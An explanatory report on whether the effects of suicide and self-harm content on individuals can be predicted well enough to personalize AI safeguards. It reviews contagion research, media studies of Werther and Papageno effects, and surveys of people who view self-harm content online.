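# Can the Risk of Exposure to Self-Harm Content Be Predicted Well Enough to Personalize Safeguards?

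## What does it mean to fit self-harm safeguards to the person?

Generative AI systems, which produce text or images on request, have safeguards for suicide and self-harm content. A safeguard is any rule, filter or trained behavior that limits or shapes what the system produces. Personalizing a safeguard means letting the system answer the same request differently for different users, based on the information it has or infers about each of them. This is appealing because depictions of self-harm seem to hurt some people, leave most unaffected and help others. It is less clear whether anyone can tell these people apart in advance. Most of the relevant research comes from suicide prevention and media studies, which began working on the problem long before chatbots existed.

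Suppose three people ask a chatbot to write a short story in which a character self-harms. One is a novelist, another is a father trying to write about his daughter, who died by suicide last year, and the third is a fifteen-year-old in crisis who wants to read about somebody in the same state. The story might comfort the father or be unbearable to him, and it might bring the teenager closer to acting or make her feel less alone. The system has only the request and any information held about the account to tell them apart. A novelist may also be in crisis, and a teenager who has learned that the chatbot helps writers can say that she is one.

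OpenAI has published a rule for how ChatGPT should handle a similar request. Its *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* says the model should by default give no instructions for suicide, but should help an adult who wants a fictional story that depicts one. According to heise online's *Sam Altman talks about ChatGPT for young people in a blog post*, the chatbot should not help teenagers write texts depicting suicide, even as fiction. The novelist and the father would therefore get their story and the fifteen-year-old would not, provided the system correctly identifies which user is fifteen. On its own, though, the rule would treat an adult in crisis the same way as the novelist.

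### Four kinds of content

A request for "a story about self-harm" doesn't specify what the story should contain. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, gives examples of self-harm content in its *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025), which advises social media and search services on what they must keep from children under the Online Safety Act 2023. The guidance concerns children rather than adults, but its examples sort fairly well into four kinds of content.

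Information on methods is anything that tells a reader how to self-harm, whatever its author intended. Ofcom's test is whether a description has enough detail for someone to copy, and Ofcom adds that even minimal instructions for self-harm can meet it.

Graphic depiction shows the act or the injury, in words or pictures. Ofcom includes images of wounds shown without appropriate context, and treats synthetic images like real ones. It excludes healed scars that happen to be visible. Graphic depictions often appear alongside instructions a reader could copy, but either can appear without the other.

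Discussion of distress deals with the thoughts and feelings around self-harm. Ofcom does not count an account of someone's own suicidal thoughts as harmful suicide content if it contains no detail about methods and no encouragement, although such an account may still be unsuitable for younger children.

Ofcom credits stories of recovery from self-harm with giving hope and challenging stigma. It also warns that some children, including those in crisis, are more likely to take encouragement or instruction from some recovery content, whatever its author intended. A detailed account of recovery can include instructions for self-harm.

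Tone matters in all four. Ofcom counts content that glamourises, romanticises or normalises suicide as encouraging it, so a story can count as encouragement even if it contains no method or blood. Services should apply the same definition to a poem or short story as to any other post.

A short story can contain all four kinds, and a writer can drop one and keep the others. A novelist needs readers to believe the scene, which rarely requires a usable procedure. A system that wrote the story but left out methods for everyone would meet much of the demand without knowing anything about the user. Personalization helps only where the right treatment varies from person to person, and that seems least likely for information on methods. Some existing rules already have a uniform core. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes how the company blocks image outputs with self-harm for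 everyone and adds stronger protections for minors.

### The vocabulary of harm and help

Self-harm means deliberately injuring or poisoning oneself, with or without intent to die. This follows NICE, the British body that writes clinical guidelines, whose *Terms used in this guideline* defines self-harm as intentional self-poisoning or injury "irrespective of the apparent purpose of the act". A suicide attempt is therefore one form of self-harm. Other bodies separate the two, as Ofcom does with its categories for suicide content and self-harm content, so figures for "self-harm" from different sources may cover different acts.

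Suicidal ideation is thinking about ending one's life. NIMH's *Suicide*, a reference page from the US National Institute of Mental Health, also includes planning suicide in the term. Ideation therefore covers both a passing wish and a detailed plan, but not acting on either.

Exposure is seeing, reading or hearing content about suicide or self-harm. Ofcom's *Protecting people from online suicide and self-harm material* (2025) notes that people may look for such content, come across it by accident or receive it from a recommendation algorithm. Public health writers use the word more broadly. *Background and Rationale*, part of guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (Ballesteros, Ivey-Stephenson and colleagues, 2024), calls exposure direct when a person had a personal connection to someone who died by suicide, and indirect when it comes through news reports or social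 media. The father in the example has already had direct exposure. Asking a chatbot for a story is indirect exposure that the user seeks without knowing exactly what the chatbot will write.

Contagion is a rise in suicide or self-harm caused by exposure to another person's suicide or self-harm. In *Suicide Contagion*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2014) reviewed how researchers use the word and found that some mean only a cluster of deaths close together in time or place, while others mean a mechanism such as imitation. They object that the first usage is circular because it treats closeness as proof that something spread. Several deaths in one institution might instead share a cause, such as poor management.

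Publicity may raise or lower suicide risk. The Werther effect is an increase in suicides after publicity about a suicide. According to Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, the American sociologist David Phillips coined the term in 1974, naming it after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, whose readers reportedly imitated him. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal ideation or suicides after stories of people who came through a crisis. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, named it after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who despairs at losing his beloved until three boys remind him of other ways to cope.

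### Three claims inside one proposal

Both effects concern populations. If the number of suicides in a country stays flat after a film comes out, the film may have affected nobody, or it may have harmed some viewers and helped about as many others. A safeguard for the individual needs to know which of these happened, and to whom. The proposal to personalize therefore rests on three separate claims:

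1. The effect of exposure differs between people.
2. Someone can predict the difference before the exposure takes place.
3. The prediction is good enough, given what mistakes cost.

The first claim requires the same content to have different effects on different people. If the outcome depended almost entirely on the story rather than the reader, the claim would fail, and the sensible safeguard would be to edit the story for everyone. Observing that some people who read such content later harm themselves and others do not is not enough to support the claim, because they might have differed just as much without reading it.

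The second claim could be false even if people differ widely. The outcome for the fifteen-year-old may depend on a quarrel an hour earlier that she never mentions. A chatbot has to act before it writes the story, so it can't use a difference that appears only afterwards, though a researcher might find it interesting. The chatbot also has to rely on what it can observe, which is much less than a psychiatrist can learn in an interview.

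The third claim involves values as well as evidence. A predictor can be clearly better than guesswork and still too weak to act on, if a wrong call may contribute to a death and a right one makes a chapter somewhat better. Caution can also do harm. If the system refuses, the father may feel that yet again he has found no one willing to talk about his daughter. How good a prediction must be depends on how one weighs these losses and on what the system does with the prediction.

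Evidence for one claim does not by itself support the next. If a trial showed that people with depression reacted worse to a film than other viewers did, that would support the first claim. It would support the second only if the system could recognize depression in a user before responding, and it would not show whether the third is true.

### Tightening and loosening

A system can use a prediction to tighten safeguards, adding restrictions for users who seem to be in danger while everyone else keeps the default. It can also use a prediction to loosen safeguards, removing restrictions for users it classifies as resilient, meaning unlikely to come to harm.

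Several of OpenAI's published measures tighten safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary-looking request may mean something else after earlier signs of distress, and that the company trains the model to be more careful when such signs appear. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes extra care on self-harm and suicide for users who give their age as under 18. The rule on fiction for adults is closer to loosening safeguards, but it depends on age and the kind of request, without any finding that the particular adult can cope. Fitting safeguards more closely to the person is technically possible, since researchers have built image generators that take a user profile as an input, as in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025).

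Any difference in treatment can be described as stricter for one group or more relaxed for the other, so "stricter for teenagers" and "more relaxed for adults" may describe the same pair of rules. The right description depends on the default, which is the answer the system would give to a user about whom it had no information.

Mistakes have different consequences when a system tightens safeguards than when it loosens them. If a system that only tightens overlooks the fifteen-year-old, she gets the default answer, as she would have without personalization. If it wrongly flags the novelist, he gets a refusal or a helpline number and is annoyed, perhaps with reason. But if a system that loosens mistakes the fifteen-year-old for a resilient adult, she receives something the default would have withheld, and the personalization itself causes any resulting harm. An error rate that is tolerable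 for tightening may therefore be intolerable for loosening, even when both rely on the same predictor.

### How to read a prediction

Parcels make the statistics easier to follow. A depot sends out 1,000 parcels a month along a smooth road, and 10 of them break on the way. The base rate, the share of a population in which the outcome occurs over a stated period, is 1 percent a month. A clerk looks over each parcel beforehand and flags those that seem likely to break. At the end of the month the depot counts up:

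| | Broke | Arrived whole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of broken parcels that the clerk had flagged, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of intact parcels that the clerk had left alone, here 891 of 990, or 90 percent. The depot manager, looking at a flagged parcel, wants to know how likely it is to break. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged parcels that broke, here 8 of 107, or about 7.5 percent. Even with fairly high sensitivity and specificity, most flags are false alarms because far more parcels arrive intact than break.

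This effect gets stronger as the outcome gets rarer. If only 10 parcels in 10,000 broke, a clerk with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 8 of them along with 999 sound ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 0.8 percent.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. A clerk who flagged nothing would be right about 990 parcels out of 1,000 and would miss every breakage. The row for unflagged parcels matters most for loosening safeguards. Only 2 of those 893 parcels broke, about 1 in 450, but they account for a fifth of all the breakages.

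A single parcel's baseline risk is its chance of breaking on the smooth road, and its susceptibility is how much a rougher road would change that chance. A person's baseline risk is their chance of self-harm over some period without the exposure in question, and their susceptibility is how much a given exposure changes that chance.

High baseline risk and high susceptibility need not go together. A box of badly cracked plates will probably break whether the road is smooth or rough. Thin glass in a snug carton may survive the smooth road every time but shatter on the rough one. The clerk learned from breakages on the smooth road, so he flags the plates but not the glass. If the depot then sends all the unflagged parcels down a rough shortcut, the 1 in 450 figure no longer applies, because it came from the smooth road.

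The comparison is imperfect because a rough road never benefits a parcel, while content about self-harm can help or harm a person. A story of recovery might lower a reader's risk, so a system that withheld it from the fifteen-year-old to protect her could leave her worse off.

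## Does publicity about suicide lead to more suicides?

Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist who published *Suicide* in 1897, accepted that some people are open to suggestion. But he thought imitation too rare to change a country's suicide rate, and he saw no point in stopping newspapers from printing suicide stories. Phillips made the first serious statistical challenge to that view in 1974, when he found that suicides rose after such stories appeared in the *New York Times*. Many researchers have since done similar studies. Of those that Domaradzki reviewed, 69 reported harm, 16 no effect, 4 a protective effect and 9 mixed results. An earlier tally of 55 studies by the sociologist Steven Stack found an apparent Werther effect in only 36 percent. Such tallies give careless and careful studies equal weight and don't measure the size of the effect.

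### Before and after a celebrity's death

The best estimate of the size of the effect comes from *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, a 2020 meta-analysis in the BMJ by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues. It combines the results of separate studies into one estimate. The search found 31 studies that counted suicides before and after news reports of real suicides, with a follow-up of at most two months. No study had a low risk of bias, and the main results rest on the 20 with a moderate risk.

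| News coverage | Deaths counted | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 14 |
| A celebrity's suicide, method reported | Suicides by that method | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 11 |
| Suicide in general, per additional article | All suicides | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 5 |

A rate ratio is the suicide rate after the coverage divided by the rate expected without it, so 1.13 means 13 percent more deaths. The median follow-up was 28 days for the two celebrity results and one day for general reporting.

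The 30 percent rise applies to only one method. If that method accounts for a fifth of a country's suicides, the rise adds 6 percent to the total, or less if some of those people would otherwise have died in another way. Copying a method therefore probably does not explain the whole 13 percent. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that people also identify with the dead celebrity, and that heavy coverage makes suicide look like a normal way of coping.

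The figure for general reporting does not prove that ordinary coverage is harmless. It is a ratio per article, whereas 1.13 describes everything that follows a celebrity's death. If each additional article multiplied the rate by 1.002, about 60 of them would produce a 13 percent rise. The data are also compatible with no effect. Because these studies searched for almost any article about suicide, the effects of harmful and helpful articles may have cancelled out.

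Results varied across the celebrity studies far more than chance would explain. Some of the variation is related to who died. The ratio was 1.17 in studies of entertainers and 1.08 in studies of other celebrities, some of them regional politicians whom most people would not have recognized. Three studies concerned the actor Robin Williams, and leaving out two of them lowered the overall ratio to 1.10. There were also signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished, which would make the 13 percent estimate too high. The increase can be larger in individual countries. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, examined daily deaths in South Korea from 2005 to 2018 and found 16.4 percent more suicides within a day of celebrity suicide reports.

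### How an interrupted time series works

Twenty of the 31 studies in the BMJ meta-analysis used an interrupted time series design. Suppose a country has about 100 suicides a week, with more in spring and a slow rise over the years. A researcher fits a statistical model to several years of weekly counts and projects it past the date of the celebrity's death. The model must account for the long-term trend, the seasons and autocorrelation (the tendency of neighboring weeks to resemble each other). If it predicts 400 suicides over the next four weeks and the coroners record 452, the rate ratio is 452/400, or 1.13.

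The projection estimates how many suicides there would have been if the celebrity had not died, and nobody can check it directly. If the model misses an upward trend, the estimated effect of the news will include deaths that would have happened anyway. Another event that raised suicides in the same weeks, such as a wave of layoffs, would also inflate the estimate. A follow-up of two months at most is also too short to show whether some of the deaths would have happened a little later anyway.

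Another limit of the design matters more for personalizing safeguards. Nobody knows which of the 452 people had seen the coverage, and nothing on the death certificates distinguishes the 52 extra deaths from the other 400. The people harmed by the publicity therefore can't be identified, so a prediction system can't be trained on their cases.

Survivors' accounts offer limited evidence that publicity influences suicide attempts. Domaradzki reports that after a 1996 episode of the BBC hospital drama *Casualty* showed a near-fatal suicide attempt, hospitals saw 17 percent more cases of similar self-harm in the first week, and 20 percent of patients told researchers that the program had influenced their decision. But people in a crisis may not know what influenced them, and researchers could not interview those who died.

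Mestas (2023), in *A Longitudinal Dynamic perspective on quality in journalism*, coded 14,638 Austrian articles spanning a century and found that a large volume of low-quality reporting predicted yearly increases in suicide. This is consistent with press coverage gradually affecting the public. But over a year, a rise in suicides can also lead to more articles, and a war or an economic depression can increase both.

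### One extra death per million

A 13 percent rise sounds large, but suicide is rare over any four weeks. Take a country with 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, which is 100 per million. The calculation has two steps:

- expected deaths in 28 days: 100 × 28/365 ≈ 7.7 per million
- extra deaths: 7.7 × 0.13 ≈ 1 per million

The confidence interval of 8 to 18 percent corresponds to about 0.6 to 1.4 extra suicides per million people. In an older meta-analysis of ten studies, the increase was 2.6 per million in the month after a celebrity's death. Domaradzki's review misprints this as 2.6 per 100,000, which at the same base rate would mean that suicides more than quadrupled.

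In a country of 60 million, one extra death per million is 60 deaths in four weeks, which is ample reason for an editor to change how a newspaper covers a story. For a single person, the chance of dying by suicide that month rises from 7.7 to 8.7 in a million. The effect would be hard to see even if it fell entirely on a small group. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite a US survey in which about 1 percent of adults had made suicide plans in the previous year. If every extra death came from a group of that size, there would be one extra death for every 10,000 people in the group. A clinician could treat such patients for a whole career without being able to tell whether the news had affected any of them.

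The average also doesn't show how the effect is spread across people. A rate ratio of about 1.13 could mean that everyone's risk rises by 13 percent. It could also mean that risk more than doubles for a tenth of the population, otherwise no different from the rest, and doesn't change for anyone else, or that the news causes three deaths per million and prevents two. These cases call for quite different safeguards.

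The effect of a chatbot would be even harder to study with an interrupted time series, which works because millions of people see the same story at about the same time. Chatbot users get different responses on different days, so even an effect as large as that of publicity about a celebrity's suicide might not be visible in the monthly figures.

### Fiction and *13 Reasons Why*

There is much less evidence on fiction, which is what a novelist wants when asking for a scene of self-harm. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) found only twelve usable studies of films and television, and only four of them had no more than a moderate risk of bias. Two of the four counted suicides, with a pooled rate ratio of 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27). The other two counted suicide attempts, and their ratio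 of 1.33 (0.84 to 2.09) was uncertain enough to be consistent with either a rise or a fall.

Both studies behind the 18 percent figure examined the first season of one Netflix series, *13 Reasons Why*, which limits how far the figure generalizes. The two researchers who led those studies also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The series, released at the end of March 2017, tells of a 17-year-old girl's suicide and the classmates she blamed for it. It showed her death explicitly (Netflix later removed the scene), presented seeking help as futile and suggested that a suicide might do other people good. The result might be different for a story that did none of these things.

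Two teams examined US deaths. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, used monthly rates from 2013 to 2017 in three age groups. The Associated Press reported that 190 people aged 10 to 17 died by suicide in April 2017, a rate nearly 30 percent higher than in the preceding five years. The team estimated 195 more deaths than expected in this age group over nine months. The reported rate implies about 33 million people of that age, so the excess was roughly 6 per million. Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, also found an increase, confined to young people and possibly larger in young women. Because both teams used the same national deaths, the second result only partly confirms the first. The Canadian study, by Mark Sinyor and colleagues,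 is a more independent check, and it also found more suicides among young people after the release.

Bridge and colleagues had expected girls to be affected most, since the main character is a girl, but they found an increase only in boys. In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, Romer (2020) analyzed the same monthly figures after removing the long-term trend and autocorrelation. Boys' suicides were higher than expected in April 2017, but they had been just as high in March, before anyone could watch the series, and there was no significant increase over the three months after the release. Suicides among young men aged 15 to 19 had risen by 20 percent between 2016 and 2017, which Romer thought was far too much for one television program to explain. Girls' suicides rose slightly in April, with no similar rise in March, but the April increase was not statistically significant.

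In *Romer study fails at following core principles of reanalysis*, Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied that both of their models accounted for trends and seasons, while Romer's did not account for seasons. They pointed out that Netflix had shown trailers throughout March, that the series also includes a boy's suicide attempt, and that Romer had reproduced the April rise. In *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, Romer (2020) argued that a trailer was unlikely to be as contagious as the series. Google searches about suicide had not risen noticeably before the release, and use of a crisis text line did not change in March and fell sharply after the release. Romer added that the forecasting method projected a straight line, although boys' suicides had been following an upward curve.

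Romer has the stronger argument about the boys. A cause should come before its effect, and the case for the trailers looks like an explanation added after the fact. Weekly counts, which both sides would have needed to settle the matter, also support Romer. Adolescent suicides tend to rise from March to April in any year, and once a model allows for that, the boys' figures for 2017 show no sign of an effect from the series. An effect on girls could still be missing from the death counts, because girls more often harm themselves without dying. Felton (2023), in *13 Reasons Why Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits for Self-Harm*, found a temporary spike in such visits among teenage girls in the United States, which is closer to what contagion theory predicted.

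Romer also suggested that the series may have harmed some girls and helped others, with little change in the total number of suicides. A survey of people who watched the second season gave some support to this idea, though Bridge and colleagues saw no sign of a benefit in the deaths after the first season. Monthly totals cannot show whether harm to some girls was offset by benefit to others.

### Friends, classmates and clusters

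Unlike studies of news coverage, studies of friends and classmates can record who was exposed. Gavan and colleagues (2026) pooled 65 publications with just over a million participants, excluding exposure through family or the media. The National Elf Service's *Can You 'Catch' Suicide?* reports that people who knew of suicidal thoughts or behavior in their social circle had 2.77 times the odds of being suicidal themselves. The odds ratio was 3.22 for friends and 2.21 for peers, with no significant increase for acquaintances. Exposure was not linked to a higher risk of dying by suicide.

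These ratios are far larger than 1.13, but they measure something different. The celebrity figure is an average over a whole country, including everyone who ignored the news. The figure for friends compares exposed people with unexposed people, and the two groups may have differed before the exposure.

Friends tend to be alike from the start. Two girls may become close because both are depressed, or because the same classmates are bullying them both. If one attempts suicide and the other does so a few months later, the first attempt may have contributed, or the second might have happened anyway. The link is stronger for friends than for acquaintances, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because people are probably both more influenced by their close friends and more similar to them. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis collected data at only one point in time, so they often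 could not establish which friend's difficulties came first. The reviewers rated only 7 of the studies as good.

Following people over time removes part of the problem. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,098 people aged 13 to 22 who had never attempted suicide and followed them for 24 months. Those who had learned of an attempt in their social network in the past year were 2.78 times as likely to report an attempt of their own during the follow-up, according to Psychiatric News' *Social Exposure to Suicide Attempts May Raise Suicide Risk in Youth*. Adjusting for depression lowered this only to 2.43, so shared depression is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers had no information on bullying, conflict or the quality of the friendships, any of which might have contributed to both attempts. Exposure did not predict new suicidal thoughts. A friend's attempt may do more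 to move people who already have suicidal thoughts to act on them than to start such thoughts. If so, a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts would miss much of the effect.

Suicide clusters raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Direct Socialization of Suicide Risk in Adolescent Friendships* traces interest in social influence on suicide to the early twentieth century, when researchers began to document clusters. As Cheng and colleagues warned, deaths in a cluster may share a cause without one having led to the next. To tell which happened at a school, a researcher would need to know how the students were doing before the first death, but it is usually too late to find out by the time anyone recognizes a cluster.

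### Stories of coping

If depictions of death can raise the number of suicides, accounts of survival might lower it. *Is the narrative the message?* (Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 6,367 articles that Toronto readers could have seen between 2011 and 2014. Of these, 2,882 had a potentially harmful narrative, describing either a celebrity's suicide or someone else's suicide and its method. Another 355 had a potentially protective narrative, with at least one helpful element, such as an alternative to suicide or a message of hope, and no mention of any attempt or death. The researchers compared the number of suicides in Toronto in the week before each article with the numbers in the four weeks after it.

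Suicides tended to fall after the protective articles, rise or level off after the harmful ones, and hardly change after the rest. This pattern fits the Papageno effect, but the study's design makes it hard to attribute a change to any particular article. An average of about 14 harmful articles and one or two protective ones appeared each week, so nearly every week in the study came after articles of both kinds, but the analysis treated each article as a separate event. The number of protective articles also more than doubled over the four years, so their effect could be confused with the effects of other changes in the city.

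Hawley and colleagues counted an article as protective only if it left out suicidal behavior, so their result is not evidence about stories in which a character self-harms and then recovers. Such stories are closer to what a user might ask a chatbot to write.

A song by the American rapper Logic offers a cleaner case because it came out on a known date. Its title was a crisis line's phone number. Calls to the line rose steeply, and suicides fell during the periods when people discussed the song most on social media. This is again a count of deaths, so it shares the limits of the celebrity studies. Its advantage over them is that the extra calls show that some listeners did what the song encouraged.

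### Guidelines for the press

Newspapers cannot control who reads a story, so suicide prevention organizations have tried to change how suicide is reported. The World Health Organization and many countries have issued guidelines for journalists on leaving out the method, avoiding sensational language and saying where to find help. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya et al., 2026) pooled 15 studies from 11 countries that compared the periods before and after such guidelines came out.

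Reporting improved in some respects. The share of items that left out the method rose by about a third (risk ratio 1.33), and the share that gave accurate information about suicide and its prevention rose by about half (1.56). Journalists also became somewhat less likely to blame a death on a single cause. The evidence on most of the other recommendations was unclear. These are all simple before-and-after comparisons, so journalists might have been changing their habits anyway.

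Only three studies looked at whether fewer people died. Their pooled ratio was 0.97, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.11, which is compatible with a substantial fall, no change or a rise. An effect of the expected size would have been very hard to detect with three studies. If one heavily reported celebrity suicide a year added one death per million to a yearly total of 100 per million, guidelines that prevented all of that harm would lower annual suicides by only about 1 percent.

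The three also differed widely. The largest fall was in Austria, and it was clearest in regions where the guideline writers worked closely with journalists. Canada's guidelines were less successful. Scotti Requena and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the Canadian studies, attributed this to patchy implementation and opposition from some in the press.

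## What does self-harm content online do to the people who see it?

Research on self-harm content online studies people who saw the content, usually by asking them how it affected them, whereas studies of news coverage count deaths without knowing who saw the news. *Viewing self-harm images on the internet and social media platforms* (Susi, Glover-Ford and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of how images and videos of self-harm affect viewers. All 15 reported some kind of harm, such as lower mood, stronger urges to self-harm, or self-harm that became more frequent or severe. Nine also reported benefits, including weaker urges, less isolation and encouragement to recover.

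The finding of harm in all fifteen studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers defined harm broadly. They included anything that rewards people for posting images of self-harm, since the reward might encourage more self-harm. In one German study of Instagram, for example, pictures of more severe wounds drew more comments. Those comments could plausibly encourage self-harm, but the researchers had only the posts and comments, so they could not tell whether anyone went on to self-harm more. Susi and colleagues also excluded studies that dealt only with text, fiction or recovery initiatives. These exclusions matter because the novelist wants text and fiction from a chatbot, and a benefit seems most likely from recovery initiatives.

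### Why the review supports no causal conclusion

None of the 15 studies established that the images caused the effects. Seven were quantitative, seven were qualitative and one was mixed. The reviewers rated eight of the 15 as high quality, but even a high-quality interview study can't show cause and effect. Most of the researchers interviewed people, gave them a questionnaire once, or read what they had posted. Only one team followed the same people over time. Two teams ran experiments in which they chose what participants saw, but they measured immediate reactions, such as a fall in mood, not later self-harm.

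People who already self-harm are more likely to look for such images, so a link between viewing and self-harm would exist even if the images had no effect. At least 11 of the studies included people with a history of self-harm or suicidality. The psychologist Rachel Moseley, commenting on the review for the Science Media Centre, pointed out that in many of the studies nobody knew whether the viewers already self-harmed. She added that by the time people search for these images, they may already be lonely, used to seeing injuries and convinced that they deserve pain.

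The choice of method may also bias the results. Studies of comments miss the many users who view posts without commenting. *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram* (Picardo, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier suggestion that interviews and mixed methods tend to give a more favorable picture of the internet's effect on self-harm than purely quantitative studies. Only one of the ten Instagram studies it found examined whether seeing self-harm posts was related to self-harm offline.

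### How content might do harm

Normalization means that viewers come to see self-harm as more common or acceptable than it is. Moseley described several barriers that keep most people from self-harming, including not knowing about it, expecting disapproval and being repelled by wounds. Seeing images in a sympathetic community could weaken all three. Many users say something like this happened to them. But Susi and colleagues found only two quantitative studies that looked for any kind of contagion, so most of the evidence for normalization comes from users' own accounts.

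Imitation is easier to test, because copying should leave a pattern over time. The German researchers looked for bursts of self-harm pictures on Instagram, which would be expected if each picture prompted others, and found none. They could have missed people who copied a picture much later or didn't post the result. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (Marchant, Hawton and colleagues, 2021) describes a Canadian study of a teenager's video that drew wide publicity after her death in 2012. Emergency visits for suicidal thoughts and self-harm among Ontario children aged 11 to 17 did not rise significantly afterwards. Yet in surveys, many people who self-harm say they have copied something they saw online. These findings could all be true if content influences how people self-harm more than whether they do.

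In five of the studies that Susi and colleagues reviewed, viewers compared their own injuries with those in the images. Some felt proud if theirs looked worse or felt like failures if theirs looked milder, and a few tried to match the severity of what they saw. But severe images put other viewers off self-harm, so the same image can affect people differently.

Images may also trigger urges directly. Goreis, Pfeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Attentional Biases and Nonsuicidal Self-Injury Urges in Adolescents*, showed pictures and text about self-injury to 50 adolescents. Those with a history of self-injury without suicidal intent paid more attention to the pictures, and this attention was associated with stronger urges. The others showed no such pattern, and neither group paid special attention to the text. The study was small and measured urges rather than self-injury itself. The difference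 between pictures and text agrees with three studies in the 2023 review, which suggested that images have a greater emotional impact.

### How content might help

The benefit with the most consistent evidence is a sense of belonging. In *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* (2025), Robinson, La Sala and colleagues asked 267 people why they had turned to social media for support with self-harm or suicide. About 41 percent wanted to connect with others who had similar experiences, 43 percent did not want to worry or burden friends and family, and 34 percent had no one to talk to in person. People's reasons for seeking support don't prove that it helped them.

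Belonging can also keep people unwell. In one study in the 2023 review, a participant's self-harm got worse because they felt they had to keep showing others that they needed help. Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, interviewed someone who had kept a recovery account. The account made this person feel less alone, but it also kept mental illness at the center of their identity and made them competitive. A researcher would struggle to classify this person as either harmed or helped.

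Some viewers say that looking at self-harm images calms them or gives them a feeling close to that of self-harming. If they then no longer feel the need to self-harm, looking has served as a substitute. In a Canadian analysis of 89 message board posts about a gallery of self-injury photographs, the writers called the photographs unhelpful in 52 percent of posts and helpful in 45 percent, in some cases because looking served as a substitute. But the evidence for substitution is thin. In a 2021 review, Marchant and colleagues found only two studies in which the benefits included viewing as an alternative to self-harm or as a creative outlet.

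*Examining the Relationship Between the Use of a Mobile Peer-Support App* (Kruzan, Whitlock and Bazarova, 2021) suggests why users disagree. The study combined repeated surveys of 268 users of the peer-support app TalkLife with the app's logs of each time they dismissed a trigger warning to see a post, so the measure of viewing did not depend on users' memory. Users who viewed more triggering posts reported stronger intentions to self-injure, but also a greater ability to resist. For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of views, intentions rose by 1.5 points and ability to resist by 1.4 points, both on five-point scales. The amount of viewing did not predict self-injury itself.

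People with strong urges to self-harm may look at such posts to hold themselves back, as Kruzan and colleagues suggest. Or the posts might strengthen the urge and also provide an outlet for it. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because the surveys asked about the same week that the logs covered. The team also started with 31 variables and discarded the weaker ones separately for each of five outcomes, which tends to produce some associations by chance.

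### Two surveys with very different figures

Robinson and colleagues adapted the questionnaire for their Australian survey from the UK survey by Marchant and colleagues, but the answers to the two surveys look hard to reconcile.

| | UK: Marchant and colleagues | Australia: Robinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | March to June 2022 | January to March 2024 |
| Respondents | 5,294 | 3,549, of whom 1,831 had seen such content |
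| Average age | 18.9 | 43.6 |
| Had self-harmed | 5,036 (95.1%) | 556 people answered questions about it |
| Content worsened mood | 34.9% | 63.3% |
| Content improved mood | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Effect depended on emotions at the time | 52.8% | Not an option |
| Effect on self-harm, among those with a history | 76.8% self-harmed more severely as a result | 16.9% self-harmed as a result |

Much of the reason the Australians seem to have fared worse on mood is that the two surveys offered different answers. British respondents could say that the effect depended on their emotions at the time, and more than half did. Australians could choose only "improved", "worsened", "neither" or "don't know", so those with mixed experiences had to pick the closest option. Among respondents who said their mood had either improved or worsened, 96 percent of the British and 95 percent of the Australians said it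 had worsened. The British question covered sharing content as well as seeing it.

The people who answered "it depends" matter most for personalizing safeguards. If they are right, a system that classed a user as resilient could be wrong about that user a few days later.

The gap on self-harm is in the opposite direction and much larger. Age explains only part of it. The British sample was mostly teenagers, and in the Australian survey, people aged 15 to 25 had about four times the odds of older adults of saying that content had led them to self-harm (odds ratio 4.02, 95% confidence interval 2.42 to 6.86). But even if everyone behind the 16.9 percent had been over 25, an assumption that overstates the effect of age, multiplying their odds by four would raise the figure to only about 45 percent, far below 76.8 percent.

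Recruitment probably explains much of the rest. The British team recruited through social media campaigns and a register of people willing to take part in self-harm research, and it excluded anyone who had never seen self-harm content online. People badly affected by such content have more reason than others to answer 55 questions about it without payment. The Australian team recruited mostly from a commercial survey panel, whose members had not joined because of self-harm, and set quotas for age, gender and area. It then added more young people, so its figures do not describe the whole country either.

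The wording also differs. Someone who would have self-harmed anyway can truthfully say that an image made the injury more severe, but not that the image was the reason for it. And many of the British respondents first saw self-harm content before 2019, when the large platforms tightened their rules. More than two-thirds were between 11 and 14 at the time.

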